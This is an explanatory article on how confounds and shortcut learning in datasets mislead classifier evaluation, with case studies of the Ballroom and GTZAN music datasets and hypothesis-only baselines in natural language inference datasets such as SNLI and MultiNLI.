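# How to expose confounds in datasets before models are trained and deployed

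## What a dataset confound is and why an ordinary test misses it

A classifier is a program that learns to sort new examples by training on examples whose correct answers, or labels, are already known. These labelled examples make up a dataset. A confound is a property of the data that varies with the label but is not part of the intended task. If nearly every photograph labelled "cow" shows a field, grass is a confound, and a program that detects grass can score well without being able to recognise a cow. People will notice the fault only when they test the program on a cow somewhere without grass, such as a beach.

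The problem is older than computers. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out answers with a hoof. *The "Horse" Inside* (Sturm, 2016) retells the investigation that Oskar Pfungst published in 1911. It took controlled experiments to discover that the horse was responding to involuntary, nearly undetectable cues from his questioners.

Researchers don't agree on a name for such cases. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, complain that separate communities pursue the same goal under different names and mostly cite their own work. The most useful name is "shortcut", which Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) popularized in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. A shortcut is a decision rule that uses a confound and works on the dataset but not on the task.

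A confound in a dataset does not always produce a shortcut in the model trained on it. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, built five audio datasets in which one target sound always occurred with a second sound, such as applause with laughter or running liquid with a woman's voice. They then tested each classifier on clips with and without the second sound. For liquid, average recall (the share of clips of each kind that the model gets right) fell from 0.847 with the voice to 0.579 without it. For dogs, which were paired with a clock, average recall was almost the same with the clock (0.791) as without it (0.797). The clock was just as much a confound as the voice, but the model did not depend on it.

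Label leakage is a related fault in which the model receives information about the correct answer that would not be available in real use. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a skin-cancer classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn on the skin around lesions they already judged cancerous, so the ink in the images indicated their judgment. Patients who have not yet been assessed would not have these marks. The ink was both a confound and a leak, and the two categories often overlap.

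### Why the random split picks the wrong model

Researchers usually test a classifier by randomly splitting one dataset into a training part and a test part, training on the first and reporting the score on the second. This catches a model that has merely memorised its examples, but not one that relies on a shortcut, because both parts share the same confounds.

Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with small pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A simple network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than chance when the positions varied, because it had learned to classify by location. A person would have used shape, and counting white pixels would also have worked, since the moons were smaller. All three rules fit the training pictures and the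 random-split test pictures, so nothing in that data could have led the network to use shape.

For example, suppose there are 1,000 recordings, half labelled A and half B. A nuisance cue, such as a faint hum from one of two microphones, agrees with the label in 950 of them. The intended feature, which is whatever in the sound makes a recording A or B, is harder to detect, and a model that uses it is right 80% of the time. We can test a model that uses only the hum and a model that uses only the intended feature on three test sets.

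| Test set | Model using the hum | Model using the intended feature |
|---|---|---|
| Random split (hum agrees with the label in 95%) | 95% | 80% |
| Hum balanced (agrees in 50%) | 50% | 80% |
| Hum reversed (agrees in 5%) | 5% | 80% |

Anyone who goes by the random split will choose the hum, and by a margin of fifteen points.

In a simple linear setting, a model with access to both cues follows the hum whenever they disagree. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) analyses a model whose cues err independently of one another. Logistic regression (a standard way of fitting weights) then gives each cue a weight equal to its log-odds of being right, ln(p/(1−p)), which is ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.94 for the hum and ln(0.80/0.20) ≈ 1.39 for the intended feature. Because the hum has the larger weight, the combined model makes exactly the same decisions as the hum alone and scores the same 95%, 50% and 5%.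 Within the dataset this is the right policy, since the two cues disagree in 23% of recordings and the hum is correct in 19 of every 23 such cases.

More recordings from the same two microphones would not help. In a million of them, the hum would still agree with the label about 950,000 times, and Alavi's weights are already those for unlimited data. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the link between hum and label, but it doesn't remove the link, which comes from the way people made the recordings. Geirhos and colleagues observe that shortcut opportunities in real datasets also do not disappear when the dataset grows by some orders of magnitude. Data from somewhere else, where the hum and the label are unrelated, would help.

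A network can rely on a confound even when the intended feature is easy to read. Delzer and Bender trained a network to classify the brightness of a small red square in synthetic images, where only mild noise obscured the answer. In 98% of the images, the brightness of the background agreed with the label. The network scored 97.5% on validation images with the same arrangement, but 51.1% on a test set with balanced backgrounds. On microscope slides of breast-cancer tissue from two hospitals, where the stain made one hospital's images pinkish and the other's purplish, the scores were 99.0% and 55.3%. The conditions were deliberately harsh, with 1,000 images per dataset and a network trained from scratch, but the problem could not be seen from the 99.0% validation score.

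### Models that tie on the test and part ways in use

In the microphone example, the shortcut scores higher than the intended rule on the ordinary test. D'Amour and colleagues describe a different case. They call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many predictors that score equally well on held-out data from the same source. Which predictor it returns then depends on arbitrary details, such as the random numbers that set the network's starting weights.

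Their simplest example is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of roughly β − 1/D, where β measures how readily the disease spreads and D is how long a person stays infectious. Case counts from those weeks determine only this difference, so many pairs of β and D fit the early data identically but forecast peaks that differ by orders of magnitude.

Large networks behave similarly. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of one image classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of those images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary images did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones. Ten copies of a classifier for diabetic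 eye disease also varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test.

When a shortcut outscores the intended rule on the ordinary test, as with the hum or the surgical ink, removing it lowers the score, and someone has to be willing to accept that. When models tie, a sound one may already be among them, and choosing it doesn't lower the score. But identifying it requires a different test, and one model passing that test is weak evidence that the next model from the same pipeline will pass too.

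That other test is a stress test, which changes or isolates one suspected cue and measures how the model's output responds. D'Amour and colleagues review three forms, and each would expose the hum, but only if someone already suspected it. A stratified test scores subgroups separately. If 200 of the 1,000 recordings form the test part, the hum contradicts the label in about ten, and the hum model gets all of those wrong. A shifted test uses new data that differ in a known way, such as recordings in which each microphone captured both classes equally. A contrastive test adds the hum to a single recording, or filters it out, and checks whether the model's answer changes.

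### How confounds get in

Most confounds arise during data collection, even when nobody makes a mistake. Cows stand on grass, so photographs of cows contain grass. Dance styles have characteristic tempos, so a model trained on ballroom recordings can use tempo as a proxy for style. Delzer and Bender describe how their stain example could arise in a real clinic. One hospital mainly does screening and sends in healthy tissue, while another specialises in breast cancer and sends in tumours. Each laboratory leaves its own tint on the slides, so a model trained on the pooled images would learn to tell the laboratories' equipment apart.

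The people who supply the labels can also introduce confounds. Annotators asked to write examples fall into habits of wording. As a result, a hypothesis-only baseline, a model given only the second sentence of a pair, can beat chance at guessing how the two sentences relate. Sometimes the labels are past human decisions, which carry the preferences of the people who made them. Geirhos and colleagues cite an Amazon hiring tool that was trained on such decisions and came to prefer men. Removing applicants' names did not fix this, because the names of all-women colleges also revealed gender. Deleting one column is seldom enough when other columns correlate with it.

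Files can carry marks that are unrelated to their content but reveal their class. In a well-known case that Delzer and Bender cite, an image classifier recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture. Cropping, compression and file format can also reveal the class whenever one class has gone through a processing step that the other has not.

Finally, splitting and subsampling can add faults that the original collection did not have. If copies of one record land in both the training and test sets, the model is tested on data it was trained on. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a fake-news dataset, treats such duplicates as a recognised form of leakage. Drawing a small sample can also create a confound by chance. When Delzer and Bender drew their 1,000 tissue images, the few slides that had a black bar across them were all in the healthy class, so the bar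 became a confound.

### When a check is possible, and what it can find

Confounds are easiest to prevent before collection, even though there is no data to measure yet. A researcher can ask who will supply each class, on what equipment and under what instructions to annotators, and can arrange for every site to contribute to every class. It helps to record the answers, for instance in a datasheet (a structured document published with the data), because the finished files may not contain them. Alavi, following earlier work by Lin and colleagues, notes that two different causal processes can generate identical training data but differ in which feature will stay reliable. No analysis of the examples alone can show which process produced them, so someone has to know how the data were collected, for example that a hum in the recordings came from a microphone.

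At release, a dataset's creators have all the data and can look for features that predict the label but shouldn't. They can search for duplicates and tabulate labels by source. They can also run a partial-input baseline, which gives a model too little of the input to do the task and measures how well it still predicts the label. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* uses a baseline of this kind with only the metadata as input, on the reasoning that if an experiment this easy to run succeeds, the benchmark should be scrutinized before the model. For text, *UNMASK* (2026) has a language model propose surface patterns, each written as a small rule that a computer can check as true or false for every example. Checks at this stage can reveal a cue that a model could use. They cannot establish whether a given model will use it, as the dog and clock examples show, or whether the cue will persist where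 people eventually use the model.

Before deployment, developers can stress-test the exact model that will go into service, using data from the place where it will work if available. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026), a study of fake-news and sarcasm detection, proposes three checks as a minimum: the usual held-out score, a score on at least one other dataset without retraining, and a check that accuracy does not come from the length of the texts. Such tests measure the model's behaviour directly, which nothing earlier can do, but by this stage repairing the data may mean collecting it again.

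All this works best for confounds that somebody has thought of. Some tools search for unsuspected ones, but the evidence on them is mixed. Bolaños and colleagues isolate the moments of a recording that drive a classifier's decision, have six audio-language models describe them, and condense the descriptions into a short list for a person to review. Their system clearly named three of the four shortcuts that the classifiers had learned. It described the fourth, wind behind birdsong, only as "continuous sound", and the list for dogs did not mention a clock. The lists also contained errors, such as an "explosion" that was really applause, so the reviewer still has to check them.

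Delzer and Bender had less success with images. They tried Spectral Relevance Analysis, which computes a heat map of the pixels behind each decision and groups similar maps. Pictures classified by a watermark, for example, should form their own cluster. The method was consistently accurate only for the red squares, where the confound was simply background brightness, and it gave no usable labels for four of the nine dataset versions. Fully automatic grouping almost never worked, so they drew the clusters by hand. They doubt that a practitioner who did not already know the confound could have repeated even the successes. Most of the sets had only ten images in each group of rare cases, which would strain any method. In some of the failures, the method picked up a different feature. It grouped tissue slides by the accidental black bar, and it grouped portraits sorted by hair colour according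 to their background. Neither was the confound under study, but an auditor checking those datasets before release would have wanted to know about both.

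## Dance music recognised by its tempo

Researchers in music information retrieval build programs that label recordings by genre, rhythm or mood. In 2004, Simon Dixon, Fabien Gouyon and Gerhard Widmer introduced Ballroom, a dataset for testing whether a program can recognise rhythmic patterns. It contains 698 excerpts of about half a minute from a website for ballroom dancers, each labelled with one of eight dances. A rhythmic pattern is an arrangement of timing and accents that repeats every bar or two. For example, three crotchets followed by two quavers is typical of the cha cha and the rumba. The pattern stays the same if the band plays a little faster.

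Tempo, the number of beats per minute (BPM), is a different property, and the website listed it for every recording. In 2004, the year Ballroom appeared, Gouyon, Dixon and colleagues tried to classify the excerpts by tempo alone in *Evaluating rhythmic descriptors for musical genre classification*. They used a nearest-neighbour rule, which gives a new excerpt the label of the training excerpt closest to it in tempo. The rule was right 82.3% of the time, compared with 15.9% for always guessing the most common dance.

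They also trained a decision tree, which splits tempo into ranges and assigns a dance to each. It scored slightly lower, at 78.6%, but its ranges show where each dance falls on the tempo scale. The last column of the table gives the World Sport Dance Federation's tempo rules for competition music, as Sturm lists them.

| Dance | Excerpts | Range in the decision tree (BPM) | Competition rule (BPM) |
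|---|---|---|---|
| Waltz | 111 | below 91 | 84–90 |
| Samba | 86 | 96–102 | 100–104 |
| Rumba | 97 | 102–104 | 100–108 |
| Cha cha | 111 | 104–124 | 120–128 |
| Tango | 86 | 124–141 | 124–132 |
| Jive | 60 | 141–176 | 168–176 |
| Viennese waltz | 65 | 176–180 | 174–180 |
| Quickstep | 82 | above 180 | 200–208 |

The published thresholds skip the range from 91 to 96. The tree had nine ranges, two of them for rumba, so the gap is probably the second rumba range.

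The competition rules also explain how the confound entered the dataset. *A Review of Validity and its Relationship to Music Information Research* (Sturm and Flexer, 2023) reports that the website sold CDs for ballroom competitions, whose organisers set strict tempos for each dance. The labelled music collected there therefore followed those tempo rules. A datasheet for Ballroom could have recorded this origin.

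### A warning that looked like a finding

A single-feature baseline is a partial-input baseline that uses only one measured property. Gouyon and colleagues ran one in the year the dataset was released, using only the tempo values supplied with the audio. They wanted to rank 73 descriptors of rhythm by how well each predicted the dance, and to test the common belief that tempo matters most, rather than to audit the dataset. They concluded that tempo was particularly relevant, which was true of these recordings, but did not treat the result as a problem for a dataset about rhythmic patterns.

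The study's other results also suggested that tempo mattered most. Ten rhythm descriptors that did not depend on tempo reached 51.2% alone, and adding them to tempo lowered the score from the 82.3% that tempo reached alone to 75.5%. Another 40 descriptors reached 79.6%, but they summarised the times between notes in seconds, so they could also contain information about tempo.

Programs of the time measured tempo poorly, often reporting half or twice the correct value. When tempos were computed from the audio by two different methods, the nearest-neighbour score fell to 51.7% and 41.2%. The danger may have seemed remote, since a researcher could have concluded from these scores that an automatic system had no access to tempo. Later systems could benefit from tempo without computing it explicitly.

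Sturm counted at least 24 publications that used Ballroom, including the first ones from 2004, and 20 of them used it for classification. He lists 21 best results, ranging from 66.9% to 96.1%, and six are below the 82.3% that tempo alone had achieved. The comparison is rough, since the studies divided the data differently and gave their systems different information, but it suggests how much of the reported success could have come without any knowledge of rhythm.

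Features other than tempo also predicted the labels. The bandoneon, a kind of accordion, occurs only in the tangos, and the sambas have whistles and drums that no other class has. Sturm also tried three crude statistics with no obvious musical meaning, and a nearest-neighbour rule using them was right more than 70% of the time.

### Stretching the recordings

To find out what one successful system had learned, Sturm built a neural network using the algorithms that had won the 2013 Latin-music contest at MIREX, an annual evaluation of music software. He merged the two kinds of waltz, which left seven classes, then trained the network on 492 excerpts and tested it on the other 206. It classified 190 correctly, or 92%.

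He first worked out what the system could be using. It cuts a recording into ten-second segments and measures how closely the sound resembles itself after each delay of up to four seconds. This discards nearly everything about pitch and instruments, so he could rule out melody, harmony and the bandoneon. The cue had to be in the timing, either the rhythmic pattern or the tempo.

The next step was an irrelevant-transformation test, a stress test in which the change should not affect the right answer. Sturm used two transformations. One stretches or compresses a recording in time without altering its pitch, and the other shifts the pitch without altering the duration. Neither changes the rhythmic pattern. He applied each in two directions, which he called inflation and deflation:

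1. Run the trained system on the test recordings and separate the correct answers from the errors.
2. To deflate the score, take each correctly classified recording and transform it by 1%, then 2%, and so on, until the system gets it wrong.
3. To inflate the score, take each misclassified recording and do the same until the system gets it right.
4. Note how large a change each recording needed, and recalculate the score for each maximum size of change.

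The aim is to find the smallest changes to the music that raise the system's score to perfect or lower it to chance, which is 14.3% with seven classes. Shifting the pitch by as much as 16% had little effect, but stretching the time by at most about 6% was enough to produce either result. A 5% stretch adds only a second and a half to a 30-second excerpt.

The procedure searches for a failure in each recording separately, so any system can be expected to lose some accuracy. The small size and the direction of the tempo changes are more telling. The system corrected its 16 misclassifications as the tempo of those recordings moved towards the median for their dance, and it misclassified the other 190 recordings as their tempo moved away from it. Speeding up the cha chas by an average of 3.7 BPM brought them to the edge of the competition range, and the system then classified most of them as tangos.

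Sturm next tested the system on 200 recordings without music. Each repeated a 68-millisecond burst of noise at a steady rate, between 50 and 260 times a minute. Every recording had the same trivial rhythm, yet the system assigned them to different dances with high confidence. The rates it assigned to each dance mostly matched that dance's tempo in the training data, or half or double it. When he accented every second, third or fourth burst to suggest a metre, most of the answers stayed the same. Accenting every third burst did not make the system favour the waltz, although the waltzes are the only recordings in Ballroom with three beats to the bar.

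He then went back to real music and applied larger changes of tempo. With stretches of up to 15% in either direction, the system gave 90% of the test recordings at least three different labels. Although the pattern of notes stayed the same, it labelled all the cha chas as rumbas when he set their tempo to 95–96.5 BPM, as tangos at 129–130.5, as waltzes at 139.7–143.7 and as sambas at 144.5–147.5.

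One of Sturm's predictions failed. He had expected that at some tempos every recording would get the same label, whatever its dance, but he found no such tempos. The system was therefore using something closely tied to tempo, but not tempo alone. The noise bursts suggest that it could treat some dances as if they were twice or half as fast, which would separate classes whose tempos overlap. A tempo-only classifier did about as well as the network once Sturm had doubled or halved the tempos of certain dances by hand.

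In a last experiment, Sturm tested whether the system had learned the rhythmic patterns themselves. He generated 6,020 random rhythms with drum sounds typical of the jive, all at jive tempo and with four beats to the bar, and kept the 447 that the system classified with maximum confidence. The system classified only 128 of these as jives, and it classified 122 as waltzes. Sturm heard little resemblance between the 447 rhythms and the dances the system had assigned them to. That judgement rests on his own ear, so it is weaker evidence than the stretching experiment.

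### Whether tempo is a confound at all

Sturm calls such a system a "horse", after Clever Hans. It appears to solve a problem while doing something else. A high score can come from luck, from musical understanding, or from a cue that happens to correlate with the labels. Sturm argues that people tend to consider only the first two, so when they correctly rule out luck, they conclude that the system understands music.

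As in the microphone example, the wrong system can score higher. Suppose a program recognises the rhythm of the waltz and guesses among the other six dances. Its average recall over the seven classes would be (1 + 6 × 1/6)/7 = 2/7, or about 29%. A reviewer would reject it in favour of Sturm's network, although only the program recognises any rhythm.

An obvious objection is that a system should be allowed to use tempo, because tempo helps define these dances. There are official rules about it, and the dataset's creators called it one of the most important features for telling dances apart.

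Sturm has four replies. First, tempo and rhythm are related, but researchers in the field treat them as separate things, and Dixon and colleagues designed their rhythm features to ignore tempo. Second, the federation's rules determine which music is eligible for a competition, not what makes a piece a cha cha, and several Ballroom recordings break them. Third, the dataset's stated task was to learn rhythmic patterns, so accepting tempo changes the task after the results are known. Fourth, a system that responds to tempo isn't useful to someone who wants to find or compose music with a particular rhythm.

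The third reply works against anyone who claimed to recognise rhythm, but some users of Ballroom wanted only to sort pieces into genres. Rodríguez-Algarra, Sturm and Dixon (2019), in *Characterising Confounding Effects in Music Classification Experiments through Interventions*, accept that tempo may be legitimate evidence of dance style, since the speed of a piece limits which steps are possible. They still count it as a confound when the task is to identify rhythmic patterns. This seems right, and it means that whether a property is a confound depends on what the system is for. Even as a recogniser of dance styles, though, Sturm's network is fragile, because a slight change in tempo can change its label, whereas dancers would still recognise a cha cha played slightly fast.

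Sturm and Flexer later repeated the stretching test with much simpler classifiers, which scored between 66% and 72% on the original eight classes. Stretching or compressing the recordings by at most 15% reduced every classifier's accuracy to roughly chance. They also tested these classifiers on Extended Ballroom, a collection of 3,484 recordings that other researchers had downloaded from the same website more than ten years later. Accuracy stayed between 62% and 68%.

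The second test used five times as much music, but the new recordings came from the same source, and the test could not show whether the models relied on rhythm or tempo. Seen alone, the result might have been taken for good news, since the models had generalised to new music.

### A cue that a tempo baseline would miss

The system that won the 2013 contest had competed on a different dataset, the Latin Music Dataset, which is about 4.5 times the size of Ballroom. Its labels come from two experienced dance teachers, who chose recordings according to how people dance to them. Tempo and label are less closely tied than in Ballroom. Sturm noted in 2016 that tempo did not appear to be a confound in the Latin Music Dataset, and left open what the winning system was using.

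A follow-up study, *¿El Caballo Viejo?*, rebuilt the winning system on the Latin Music Dataset and ran the stretching test. Tempo changes of at most 6% again greatly raised or lowered the score. The study concludes that the system exploits some low-level property of absolute time, but does not identify that property.

The two checks therefore find different things. A single-feature baseline is cheap and needs no trained system, but it can only test a feature that somebody has thought to measure. On the Latin Music Dataset, a baseline using tempo alone would probably have looked fairly reassuring. The irrelevant-transformation test needs a trained system and a transformation that everyone agrees is harmless. In return, it can reveal dependence on a cue that nobody can yet name. (Audio question benchmarks that a model can solve from the text alone call for the first kind of check, with the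 sound left out.)

### Repeated artists and inaudible sound in GTZAN

GTZAN is the best-known dataset for recognising musical genres. George Tzanetakis and Perry Cook introduced it in 2002 with 1,000 excerpts of 30 seconds, 100 for each of ten genres, but without a list identifying them. Sturm (2013), in *The GTZAN dataset*, found 100 published works that used it for evaluation, and only five by other researchers gave any sign that someone had listened to some of it.

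Sturm identified all but 81 of the excerpts, first with audio-fingerprinting software and then by hand. He found 50 exact repetitions and another 21 pairs of excerpts from the same recording. "Lady Marmalade" appears four times in the pop class. One recording by Queen appears under both metal and rock, so any system that gives both copies the same label will get at least one wrong.

To find mislabelled items, he collected the tags that users of the music service last.fm had given each song or artist. He counted an excerpt as mislabelled if its tags overlapped too little with the main tags of its own class or too much with those of another. By this test, "Rapper's Delight" by the Sugarhill Gang was mislabelled as disco, and two orchestral pieces by Leonard Bernstein were mislabelled as jazz.

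Repeated artists are a subtler fault. All 100 blues excerpts come from nine artists, and more than a third of the reggae excerpts are by Bob Marley. A random split puts the same artists in both the training and test sets, so a model can score well by recognising a voice or the sound of an album.

GTZAN also has a cue that people cannot hear. Rodríguez-Algarra, Sturm and Maruri-Aguilar (2016), in *Analysing Scattering-Based Music Content Analysis Systems*, studied a group of systems with some of the best scores on the dataset. The systems described sound with a bank of filters, some of which responded to frequencies below 20 Hz, the lower limit of human hearing. A simple decision tree that received only the information below 20 Hz was right 60.4% of the time on a random split, where chance is 10%. That was close to the first score published for GTZAN.

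They then filtered the frequencies below 20 Hz out of the test recordings and checked that they could not hear the difference. The accuracy of one of the stronger systems fell from 88.0% to 50.8%, and that of a simpler one from 79.2% to 31.6%. The unfamiliarity of the filtered recordings could explain some of this fall, but probably not all of it, because the decision tree's score shows that the inaudible frequencies carried information about the labels.

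The researchers then removed 70 duplicate or distorted excerpts and kept all of each artist's excerpts on the same side of the train/test split. The decision tree's score dropped from 60.4% to 22.5%. Much of the information below 20 Hz therefore probably reflected particular recordings or recording conditions, and so artists, more than genres.

### Measuring each confound separately

An artist filter, which keeps each artist on one side of the train-test split, was already an accepted remedy, but its effect on the score is hard to interpret because it changes both the training and test data. A lower score may result from the loss of artist-specific cues, weaker training material or harder test items. With only nine blues artists, there are also few ways to make the split.

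In 2019, Rodríguez-Algarra and colleagues proposed training each system once and testing it under several conditions. For each genre, their method, regulated resampling, draws 100 training excerpts at random with replacement from the genre's 100, so some repeat and about 63 different ones are included. The excerpts that were never drawn form the ordinary test set. A second, regulated test set is the same except that it leaves out every excerpt by an artist who also appears in the training set.

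If this leaves fewer than ten excerpts in the genre, the method sets aside randomly chosen artists until they supply at least ten, then redraws the training set from the remaining artists. In simulations, blues needed this step in nearly every draw and disco in almost none.

The researchers drew 40 pairs of training and test sets and trained 96 combinations of sound features and learning methods on each training set, producing 3,840 systems. They tested each system under four conditions: with and without familiar artists and, in each case, with and without the sound below 20 Hz.

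Removing familiar artists lowered average recall by 8.5 percentage points, to roughly 70% of its former value. The score for blues fell by 19 points, more than half its former value. The regulated test sets were smaller, but randomly chosen test sets of the same size showed no such fall. The ranking of the systems hardly changed.

Filtering out the inaudible sound lowered scores by 9.8 points on average, but the losses were uneven. Systems whose features extended below 20 Hz lost between 41% and 57% of their recall, depending on the features, while no other group lost more than 4%. This changed the ranking considerably, and with one set of features a learning method went from nearly the worst to the best. Researchers therefore can't dismiss the inaudible sound by saying that all systems face the same flaws, as they sometimes do when defending a flawed benchmark. That argument might be acceptable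 for the repeated artists, at least where only the order of the systems matters.

After filtering, hip-hop lost only 5.5% of its recall, the least of any genre, while jazz lost 37.2%. The filter therefore probably didn't remove sound that really belongs to a genre, such as the deep bass of hip-hop, because hip-hop should then have lost the most. For the systems that used the inaudible sound, removing both cues together reduced performance by less than the sum of the losses from removing each one separately. The researchers suggest that the two cues partly overlap because recordings by one artist tend to share recording conditions.

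Like other stress tests, the method works only on a confound that someone already suspects. The researcher must also know the confound's value for each excerpt or be able to filter it out. If GTZAN's creators had kept a list of the recordings, which other researchers had to reconstruct a decade later, they could have looked for duplicates and counted artists before release. Finding the inaudible cue would have required comparing the classes at frequencies that nobody can hear, which is a less obvious check.

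None of these researchers wants people to stop using either dataset. Sturm argued in 2013 that GTZAN's faults make it useful for testing evaluation methods, as long as people know about them. Sturm and Flexer likewise used Ballroom in 2023 to disprove a claim about rhythm recognition. They also reported that the standard experiment in the field was still to train on one part of a dataset and count correct answers on another. Their review is the most recent study discussed here, and it doesn't show how widely researchers still use Ballroom or GTZAN in 2025 and 2026.

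## Inference labels that can be read from one sentence

In natural language inference, a program receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or could be either true or false (neutral). Since the label describes a relation between the two sentences, a program that reads only the hypothesis should do only slightly better than guessing. The hypothesis-only baseline tests this.

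The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, or SNLI, made the task popular. It has 570,152 pairs. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, took their premises from existing photo captions. They showed each caption, without its photograph, to a worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The worker wrote three new captions as hypotheses: one definitely true of the photograph, one that might be true and one definitely false. About 2,500 workers took part. Because they wrote one hypothesis per label for each premise, the labels were almost equally common.

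A second dataset, MultiNLI, followed the same procedure with more varied text. In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) describe collecting 433,000 pairs from ten genres, including fiction, government documents and telephone calls. Half of the test data (the "matched" part) comes from genres that also appear in the training data, and the rest (the "mismatched" part) comes from the other genres.

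### How the workers' habits gave away the label

A worker who has to write many such sentences will look for shortcuts. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, give an example from SNLI with the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock."

| Label | Hypothesis | Habit |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | There are at least three people on a loading dock. | Make the details vaguer |
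| Neutral | A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family. | Add a purpose |
| Contradiction | A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks. | Add a negation |

Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier, on the hypotheses alone. It represents a text by its words and adjacent word pairs, and otherwise ignores word order. The table compares its accuracy with that of always guessing the most common label.

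| Test set | Most common label | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% |
| MultiNLI, matched | 35.4% | 53.9% |
| MultiNLI, mismatched | 35.2% | 52.3% |

To find the telltale words, they calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each word and each class, meaning each of the three labels:

PMI(word, class) = log [ p(word, class) / ( p(word) × p(class) ) ]

The numerator is how often the word and the class occur together, and the denominator is how often they would occur together if they were unrelated. A word unrelated to the class therefore scores log 1, or zero. With three equally common classes and natural logarithms, a word found only in contradictions scores ln 3 ≈ 1.10, even if it occurs just ten times. A word that occurs 2,000 times, 1,700 of them in contradictions, is far more useful to a classifier but scores only 0.94.

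Gururangan and colleagues corrected for this by adding 100 to the raw counts. Adding 100 to each word-class count would lower the rare word's score to about 0.06, but the common word's only to 0.85.

The high-scoring words match the habits in the example. Entailed hypotheses tend to contain general terms such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors". Neutral ones add modifiers such as "tall", "sad" and "favorite". Contradictions contain "nobody" and "no", and also "sleeping", which conflicts with almost any activity in a photograph. "Cat" also indicates contradiction, probably because so many photographs show dogs.

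The instructions may have encouraged some of these choices. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, the example of a true alternative was "There are animals outdoors", and the example of a possible one had puppies running "to catch a stick". The first contains two of the strongest signs of entailment, and the second has the kind of purpose clause that marks neutral hypotheses.

Hypothesis length was another cue. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI had nine tokens (words and punctuation marks), while 60% of the entailed ones had seven or fewer. Even the most predictive words were not very frequent, so the classifier must have combined many cues, and deleting a few words would not have fixed the dataset.

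To check SNLI's labels, four more workers relabelled each pair in about a tenth of the data, and in 98% of cases at least three of the five people agreed. This check can find wrong labels but not a confound of this kind, because each pair is correct when read alone and the pattern appears only when someone counts words across thousands of pairs.

### Easy and Hard examples

The baseline's score did not show whether models given both sentences were using the same cues, so Gururangan and colleagues divided each test set in two. They called an example Easy if the hypothesis-only classifier labelled it correctly and Hard otherwise. They then trained three of the best inference models of the time on the ordinary training data and scored them on each part.

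| Model | SNLI, all | SNLI Easy | SNLI Hard | MultiNLI matched, Easy | MultiNLI matched, Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7% | 92.4% | 69.4% | 85.3% | 55.8% |
| ESIM | 85.8% | 92.6% | 71.3% | 86.2% | 59.3% |
| DIIN | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% | 87.6% | 64.1% |

They concluded that the models relied heavily on cues in the hypothesis and that the field had overestimated its progress. The gap of 20 points or more supports them, but it could also arise because some Easy examples require only simple inferences. Going from "dog" to "animal", for example, produces a telltale word, but it is also a simple and valid inference. The full models were also doing more than copying the baseline, since they got about 70% of the Hard examples in SNLI right, and the baseline gets all of those wrong by definition.

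Gururangan and colleagues doubted that discarding the Easy examples, which is a single round of adversarial filtering, would fix the dataset. Removing every contradiction that contains "no" would leave the word mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, where it would become a new cue for those labels. They preferred to balance the cues across labels.

### Which kinds of construction were worst

Two months later, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same check on ten datasets with a neural network. They grouped the datasets by how they were made. In SNLI and MultiNLI, workers wrote the hypotheses. In a second group, programs paired or generated the sentences and people only judged them. In a third, researchers automatically converted datasets built for other language tasks. The scores below are for test sets, except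 MultiNLI's, which are for its matched development set.

| Dataset | Construction | Pairs (approx.) | Most common label | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Written by workers | 550,000 | 34.3% | 69.0% |
| MultiNLI | Written by workers | 425,000 | 35.5% | 55.5% |
| SPR | Converted | 150,000 | 65.4% | 86.6% |
| FN+ | Converted | 150,000 | 57.5% | 61.1% |
| JOCI | Judged | 30,000 | 57.3% | 62.6% |
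| SciTail | Judged | 25,000 | 60.0% | 66.6% |
| SICK | Judged | 10,000 | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| MPE | Judged | 10,000 | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| ADD-1 | Judged | 5,000 | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| DPR | Converted | 3,400 | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The hypothesis-only model gained the most over guessing, in relative terms, on the datasets with worker-written hypotheses. It doubled the guessing score on SNLI and raised it by more than half on MultiNLI. But Poliak and colleagues saw no general trend across the three kinds of construction, and the model's gain in percentage points on SPR, a converted dataset, was about as large as on MultiNLI. The model also beat the best published result on SPR, 80.6%, which came from a system that used both sentences.

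The cues also differed in kind. SPR contains hypotheses stating that something was sentient in an event, and the model could predict the label because experts, for example, are sentient and campaigns are not. Poliak and colleagues distinguish this kind of world knowledge from accidents of wording. In FN+, the cue was bad grammar. Its creators made false hypotheses by replacing a word with one that was not a paraphrase, which often made the sentence ungrammatical, as in "That is the way the system creations." In a hand-checked sample, 88% of the hypotheses that the model correctly labelled as entailed were grammatical, compared with 20% of those it correctly labelled as not entailed.

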